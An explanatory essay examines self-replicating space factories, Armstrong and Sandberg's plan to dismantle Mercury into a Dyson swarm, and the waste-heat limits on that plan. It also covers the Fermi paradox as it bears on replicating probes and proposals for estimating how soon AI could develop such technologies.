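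In June 2026, Musk said that Optimus, the humanoid robot made by his car company Tesla, would form the first von Neumann probe together with solar panels. In NASA's 100-tonne design, the solar canopy and the robots that assemble and repair things make up only about a quarter of the mass. Most of the rest is equipment for mining, chemistry, making parts and preparing the ground. Humanoid robots could operate that equipment, and perhaps build some of it with hand tools, but they could not replace an acid-leaching plant or a chip factory.

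### What machines in space can make now

Freitas (1981) wrote that existing automation technology already made it feasible to design a self-replicating lunar factory. The NASA team proposed to get there through four demonstrations on Earth:

1. A robot builds a copy of itself from finished parts and gives the copy its program. The copy then builds another.
2. The robot also builds other useful things from finished parts.
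3. It makes the parts itself from metal bars, sheets and ingots.
4. It makes the bars, sheets and ingots from ordinary rock and soil.

Researchers have built small laboratory robots that assemble copies of themselves from a few ready-made modules, which is a simple version of the first step. No robot has done this in space. On the International Space Station, 3D printers have made plastic tools and parts since 2014 and small metal pieces since 2024, always with material sent from Earth and astronauts tending the machines. On Mars, an experiment aboard NASA's Perseverance rover made 122 grams of oxygen from the atmosphere between 2021 and 2023.

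Work with lunar materials has progressed further on Earth. In 2023 the space company Blue Origin announced that it had made solar cells from imitation lunar soil. This is encouraging because solar panels are among the heaviest things a growing factory would need, and making them belongs to the fourth and hardest of NASA's steps. But Blue Origin made the cells in a laboratory, with equipment built in other factories.

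## Taking Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm

Even at the rate Musk hopes for, lunar factories would need almost four billion years to capture 1% of the Sun's power. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate that self-copying machines could surround the Sun with collectors in about 31 years. The machines would take the planet Mercury apart and turn it into a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate collectors orbiting the Sun. (The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that advanced civilisations might enclose their stars in something like this.)

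Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, both then at the University of Oxford, wanted to know how easily a civilisation could spread to other galaxies. In their plan, the swarm would power the launch of the probes.

### Exploratory engineering

Nobody can build these machines yet, so Armstrong and Sandberg use exploratory engineering, Drexler's method of reasoning from known physics. Showing that physics allows a design is the easy part, they write, and it is much harder to say when or how people could build it, or whether they ever could. They make two assumptions to narrow that gap:

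1. In the long run, people will be able to do anything that already happens in nature.
2. Machines can do any task that people can do, including building more machines.

The first assumption makes self-copying machines and artificial intelligence plausible within the next few thousand years, because cells already copy themselves and brains think. The second means that if machines can build more machines, even a huge job needs only time, energy and material.

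The first assumption has a good historical record, but it supports mining Mercury less than it seems to. Armstrong and Sandberg compare their replicator to an acorn, which they describe as a solar-powered machine that builds a factory for making more acorns. But an oak is made mostly from air and water, and nothing in nature grows on bare, airless rock. The Mercury plan therefore depends mainly on the second assumption.

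The rest of their plan depends heavily on the replicator's size. They assume it weighs 30 grams, and take Freitas's 500-tonne interstellar probe as the upper limit. With a 30-gram replicator, the swarm could launch probes towards every reachable galaxy in at most six hours, which explains the paper's title, but with a 500-tonne one this could take up to 11,400 years.

### Five assumptions and 31 years

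The Mercury calculation itself rests on five more specific assumptions:

1. The collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch to Mercury as useful power.
2. The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
3. A tenth of the power goes into throwing material off the planet, probably with electromagnetic launchers. The rest goes into processing the material, or to waste.
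4. Turning the material into collectors and moving them into the right orbits takes five years.
5. Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere around the Sun as large as Mercury's orbit, comes to 3.92 kilograms per square metre, enough for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Each new collector adds power for launching more material, and the planet is completely dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the material removed in the last four years.

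Smith (2021), in *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, notes that iron makes up only about 1% of Mercury's crust, because most of the planet's iron is in the core. Early collectors would therefore have to be made from other elements in the crust, such as aluminium, magnesium and silicon. Smith prefers to build at Mars, which is cooler and easier to reach. That makes sense for a modest swarm that supplies the Earth, but sunlight is about 15 times weaker at Mars than at Mercury, so the collectors would take much longer to gather the energy needed to build new ones.

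### The feedback loop

At Mercury's distance from the Sun, sunlight delivers about 9,160 watts per square metre, or 9.2 gigawatts per square kilometre.

- A third of that, about 3.05 gigawatts, reaches Mercury as useful power.
- A tenth of the useful power, 305 megawatts, goes into lifting.
- Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about nine megajoules, so the launcher throws up 34 kilograms a second, or 5.3 million tonnes in five years.
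- Half of this is suitable. At 3.92 kilograms per square metre, it makes about 700 square kilometres of collectors.

One square kilometre thus becomes about 700 in a five-year cycle, which is between nine and ten doublings, or roughly one every six months. The complete sphere has an area of 4.2 × 10^16 square kilometres. About six cycles are enough to reach it, since 700^6 is about 1.2 × 10^17.

Energy hardly limits this growth. A square metre of collector needs less than three days to supply the energy to launch its replacement. Nearly all of the six-month doubling time comes from the five years of processing and transport. Applying Binder's formula for construction delays to the same figures gives a doubling time of about eight months, because material launched late in one cycle also arrives late in the next. The whole job then takes about 35 years instead of 31.

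Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the details matter little as long as the loop works. The simple version of the calculation bears them out:

| Change | Years to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Start with a hundredth of the panels | 33 |
| Use a tenth as much energy for lifting | 45 |
| Take ten years over processing instead of five | 53 |
| All three changes | 87 |

None of these changes tests whether the loop works. The calculations cover energy and collectors but leave out the mines, smelters, launchers and repair shops, which would also have to multiply 700-fold every five years. NASA's lunar seed, by comparison, was to double once every working year, and its designers never listed all its parts. By the final years on Mercury, the launchers would have to send up more than ten times as much material every second as humanity now extracts in a year.

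The energy allowance for processing, at least, looks reasonable. Lifting a kilogram takes nine megajoules, and the plan allows another 81 for everything else. Smelting a kilogram of aluminium takes about 50 megajoules today.

### The heat problem

Some critics objected that mirrors cannot focus sunlight to make anything hotter than the Sun's surface, so the swarm could never deliver so much power to a small planet. Sandberg replied that the swarm would turn sunlight into electricity or microwaves and beam the power down, rather than shine the light at Mercury. The objection fails because such a system gives off most of its waste heat elsewhere, which lets it heat its target beyond the temperature of the Sun's surface.

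The power would still turn into heat once machines on Mercury had used it. The blogger thequantummilkman, in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, works out how hot the planet would become. A surface of area A at temperature T radiates σAT⁴, the same law that governs a satellite's radiators. Mercury has an area of about 7.4 × 10^13 square metres. If the Sun's whole output, 3.8 × 10^26 watts, became heat there, the surface would have to reach

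T = (3.8 × 10^26 / (5.67 × 10^−8 × 7.4 × 10^13))^(1/4) ≈ 97,000 kelvins

to radiate it all away. The Sun's own surface is at about 5,800 kelvins.

Rock and iron melt at around 2,000 kelvins or below. At that temperature, Mercury radiates only about 6.7 × 10^19 watts. Taking the whole planet apart against its own gravity requires 1.8 × 10^30 joules. If half of the energy lifts material and half becomes heat, the lifting takes

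1.8 × 10^30 / (6.7 × 10^19) ≈ 2.7 × 10^10 seconds, or about 850 years.

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that only a tenth of the energy goes into lifting material off Mercury. If the other nine-tenths becomes heat, taking the planet apart takes nine times as long.

| Highest surface temperature | Half the energy becomes heat | Nine-tenths becomes heat |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 14,000 years | 120,000 years |
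| 2,000 K | 850 years | 7,700 years |
| 3,000 K, where iron and rock boil | 170 years | 1,500 years |
| 4,000 K, near the highest known melting point | 53 years | 480 years |

Each of these times should be about two-thirds longer, because the planet's surface shrinks as machines remove material.

The original schedule would reach the heat limit after about 18 years. From then on, growth is linear, as it was for Freitas's gray goo. By then the swarm would catch less than a millionth of the Sun's light but deliver about four million times as much power as humanity uses today. The heat limit therefore rules out building a full swarm of heavy collectors in 31 years, but it still allows an enormous space industry.

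### Thinner collectors and asteroids

Storing the heat inside Mercury would not help for long. At full power, the whole planet would melt within hours even if the heat spread evenly, which it would not, because heat travels only about 25 metres through rock in ten years. Thequantummilkman also considers throwing material just above the surface, where passing satellites would catch it and carry some of the heat away. Nobody has worked out whether the satellites would survive the impact.

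Using less material looks more promising. If the collectors were 100 times lighter, the swarm would need only 1% of Mercury. Lifting that much would take about 1.7% of the energy needed for the whole planet, which would cut the 850 years to 14 and the 7,700 years to about 130.

Sandberg has since come to prefer foils so light that the pressure of sunlight holds them up against the Sun's gravity. Since both forces weaken with the square of distance, the same foil would float anywhere around the Sun. For a foil that absorbs all the light that hits it, the mass per square metre is

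L / (4πGMc) ≈ 0.8 grams

where L is the Sun's power output, M its mass, G the gravitational constant and c the speed of light. A complete sphere of such foil at Mercury's distance would weigh about 3 × 10^19 kilograms, little more than 1% of the asteroid belt. Sandberg concluded that Mercury could stay where it is and a few of the largest asteroids would do.

It would be extremely hard to make such light foil useful. Kitchen foil weighs roughly 50 times as much, and a single half-micrometre perovskite layer like those in Binder's solar film would weigh about 2 grams per square metre. Most of the foil would probably have to be mirrors that direct light to a smaller number of power stations. The power stations would add mass, so a real swarm would be heavier than this minimum.

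Asteroids would also ease the heat problem, because the energy needed to take a body apart grows with the fifth power of its radius, while its surface area grows only with the square. A thousand bodies as dense as Mercury and a tenth as wide would together have Mercury's mass. At 2,000 kelvins, machines working on all of them at once could dismantle them in about ten months, compared with 850 years for Mercury. However, the real asteroid belt has less than 1% of Mercury's mass, so this works only with thin collectors, and sunlight there is about 50 times weaker than at Mercury.

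Sandberg accepted that waste heat could slow overly concentrated mining, but his main worry was how to decide how many machines of each kind to build at each stage. Binder's input–output tables address a similar problem for Earth's economy, where the industries already exist, but somebody would first have to design the industries for a mine in space.

### Forty-four doublings

Smith puts humanity's energy use in 2019 at 18.5 terawatts. Compared with that, or with a round 20 terawatts, the Sun's output is about 44 doublings away:

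log₂(3.8 × 10^26 / (2 × 10^13)) ≈ 44

| Power | Watts | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|
| Human energy use | 2 × 10^13 | 0 |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 | 13 |
| The Mercury swarm when it reaches the heat limit | 7 × 10^19 | 22 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 | 44 |

At 2% growth a year, 44 doublings would take about 1,500 years. At one doubling a year, the early pace that Forethought and Binder estimate for robot industry on Earth, they would take 44 years. Industry would have to move off the Earth long before the 13th doubling, because its waste heat would make the planet too hot. Exponential growth in energy use within the solar system is therefore temporary on any of these assumptions, although it could multiply today's industry by 20 trillion before it ends.

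The 45th doubling would need another star. Alpha Centauri A, the nearest one like the Sun, is 4.4 light years away, so a probe travelling at half the speed of light would take almost nine years to arrive. An industry that had been doubling every six months would stop doubling until then.

Beyond that point, geometry sets the pace. If settlers or machines spread in all directions at a speed v, then after t years they have reached

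N = (4π/3) × n × (vt)³

stars, where n is the number of stars per unit of volume. The cube of time grows quickly at first and then ever more slowly in percentage terms. Its growth rate is 3/t, and each doubling takes 26% of the time that has already passed. At the speed of light, the first 10,000 or so stars would take 100 years and the next 10,000 another 26. After 10,000 years, a doubling would take about 2,600. (By then growth would be slower still, because the Galaxy is a disc only a thousand or so light years thick, and a wave that has outgrown its thickness spreads only with the square of time.)

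An economy that doubled every year would outgrow even a sphere expanding at the speed of light after about 4.3 years, roughly when the sphere's edge reached the nearest star. No improvement in the machines can change this, because however fast they copy themselves at the edge, most of the population is far behind it and has no fresh material.

*Prospects of SETI by small size optical telescopes* (2021) describes the same limit on a smaller scale, with tiny probes that consume a cloud of hydrogen and multiply on a timescale of about two and a half years. Their exponential growth ends at the edge of the cloud, because new probes have to travel further to find material.

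### Why nobody has seen alien replicators

Even with cubic growth, self-copying probes could spread across the Galaxy in much less time than it has existed. If even one civilisation had released them long ago, they should have arrived here already. The physicist Frank Tipler argued this in 1980 and summed up his conclusion in the title of a shorter article, *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist* (Tipler, 1981). The absence of probes also matters for forecasts about our own future, because one possible explanation is that such machines cannot work.

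Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, cites estimates that probes could fill the Galaxy in 4 million to 300 million years. The Galaxy is about 10 billion years old. Wiley then estimates how many should be in the solar system by multiplying four guesses:

- the number of societies that have ever arisen around stars, including colonies (at least 100,000)
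- the share of them that send out probes (at least 0.1)
- the number of missions each one sends (at least 1)
- the share of the Galaxy that each mission reaches (at least 0.01)

The lowest guesses give 100 probes, and the highest give 100 billion. Since nobody has found any, at least one guess is probably far too high, but we can't tell which from the calculation. If no other society ever arose, the number of probes is zero, even if the technology would work.

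In 1983, the astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague William Newman replied that wise civilisations would never build self-replicating probes, because a copying error might remove the limits on a probe's reproduction. According to Wiley, they warned that the probe's descendants could then turn all the matter in the Galaxy into more probes.

Tipler had already answered part of this by arguing that engineers, unlike evolution, have foresight and could design probes so that a faulty copy would not work at all. Wiley adds that filling the Galaxy would take about 100 billion replications, whereas the human body goes through 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. The comparison is encouraging but loose, because a probe may be harder to copy safely than a cell, and a cancer dies with its host while a rogue probe's descendants could keep spreading.

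A bigger weakness of Sagan and Newman's reply is that it explains an empty sky only if every civilisation able to build the probes, and every group within it, refrains. Armstrong and Sandberg list several motives that could break this restraint, including escape from a dominant power and fear that someone else will expand first. Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, also objects that Sagan and Newman considered only probes with very poor instructions. A civilisation worried about runaway copying could program its probes to stop copying themselves.

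Others think the probes might spread less well than Tipler assumed. The astronomer Christopher Chyba and the biologist Kevin Hand suggested that mutant probes would begin to prey on the rest. Wiley answers that the predators could rarely catch up, because the healthy probes would keep moving outwards at full speed. According to *Fermi and Lotka* (2018), probes could in principle multiply exponentially, but they might face so many hazards that they spread much more slowly, as living species do. In that case, their absence would be weaker evidence that alien civilisations don't exist.

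Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, extends the argument to the whole universe. In his model, expansion waves start at random in different galaxies and spread at a constant speed. If X is the average number of waves that would have reached a galaxy by now, the fraction of galaxies filled is

f = 1 − e^(−X)

An X of 0.69 fills half of them, and ten times as many waves fill 99.9%. Waves moving at a tenth of the speed of light would fill half the universe if more than about one galaxy in a million had started one. Kipping told Universe Today that he had expected the expansion of the universe to isolate most galaxies from such slow waves, and was surprised that it didn't.

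He compares this result mainly with the fact that we exist. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because people could only find themselves in a place that no wave had taken over. Direct searches avoid this problem. A Dyson swarm has to give off the energy it collects as heat, so it should glow in the infrared. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) credits Project Hephaistos with the strongest limits from such searches. In 2024 that project picked out seven candidates from about five million stars. Radio observations soon suggested that background galaxies explained at least three of them, and nobody has confirmed a swarm anywhere.

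The silence therefore rules out a universe in which intelligent life is common, replicators are easy to build and their owners usually let them spread, but it doesn't show which of the three is wrong. Gertz (2020), in *There's No Place Like Home (In Our Own Solar System)*, suggests that technology may level off well before anyone can enclose a star. Armstrong and Sandberg mention a similar possibility, such as a basic limit on what machines can do by themselves, but note that it would have to stop every species. If intelligent life is very rare, the silence is no evidence against self-copying industry here.

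### Quiet expansion

A civilisation might also send out machines without enclosing any stars. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, proposes that advanced civilisations would spread as insurance rather than conquest, using small, slow probes that carry archives, instruments and perhaps the means to restart life. This would require an industry that AI can run, repair and extend away from the home planet, and Ivliev guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from having one.

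The probes would be cheap. One that weighed 10 kilograms and travelled at 1% of the speed of light would have a kinetic energy of

½ × 10 × (3 × 10^6)² = 4.5 × 10^13 joules

which is about nine hours of the sunlight that falls on one square kilometre near the Earth. A civilisation could send one a year to the 10,000 or so nearest stars. If each successful probe made two or three more from local material, there would be between a million and a billion of them after a few million years. That is only about 7 to 17 doublings, many thousands of times slower than the growth in the Mercury plan. Ivliev expects the builders to limit copying deliberately, which is his answer to Sagan and Newman.

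He argues that almost any civilisation with the technology should do this, because a backup is worth having if

pV > c

where p is the chance of a disaster that would destroy a civilisation without backups, V the value it places on its survival and c the cost of the probes. Since c is tiny, even a small p seems to be enough. But the inequality leaves out the chance, q, that the probes themselves cause such a disaster. Including it gives (p − q)V > c, and then cheap probes are a good idea only if they are also safer than going without them. Sagan and Newman could accept Ivliev's costs and still refuse to launch.

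Quiet probes would be hard to find, so surveys for Dyson swarms provide little evidence about them. Ivliev nevertheless thinks no old civilisation with this technology arose close enough to reach us, since otherwise some of its probes should be in the solar system. He suggests looking for them on the Moon, asteroids and in stable orbits. So far, people have examined very little of that territory closely enough to notice a 10-kilogram object.

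His proposal distinguishes being able to build self-copying machines from deciding to multiply them. Schmidhuber's trillions of factories in the asteroid belt require both. A civilisation that wanted only backups might have working replicators and still leave nearly all of the asteroids alone.

### How hard would it be?

Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho argue in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that hardly anyone tries to work out how soon humanity could have such machines. Many writers expect nanotechnology, Dyson swarms and near-light-speed spacecraft within a few years of AI taking over AI research. Denain and Ho find it plausible that AI would then improve very quickly. But the dates for the other inventions also depend on how hard each one is to develop, which forecasters have given much less thought.

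They propose a procedure with three steps:

1. Choose one technology and define it exactly.
2. State what the AI can do, how many copies run, how fast they work and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long the AI would take to develop the technology, or what resources it would need.

They could think of only one public example, Binder's design for fast-growing solar power.

One objection is that the future is too uncertain for such estimates to be useful. Denain and Ho answer with two successes of exploratory engineering, Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets and Arthur C. Clarke's proposal for communications satellites, made about 19 years before such satellites were in use. They admit choosing these examples because they worked, and that a list of failures might look much worse. Tsiolkovsky and Clarke also each described a single kind of machine that people would build in existing factories,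 whereas the Mercury plan needs a whole industry that can reproduce itself.

Another objection is that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would invent. Denain and Ho suggest starting with something easier to picture, such as a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If these AIs could develop a technology within a few years, smarter ones could too. If they probably couldn't, people would at least know which further abilities they were arguing about.

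Armstrong and Sandberg count their 31 years from when the first square kilometre of panels is running on Mercury, with machines beside it that can mine, smelt, launch and build more of themselves. An estimate of the kind Denain and Ho want would cover the years before that. It would have to include how many designs the AI would need to test, how many tests would need real rock and heat, and how long each would take.
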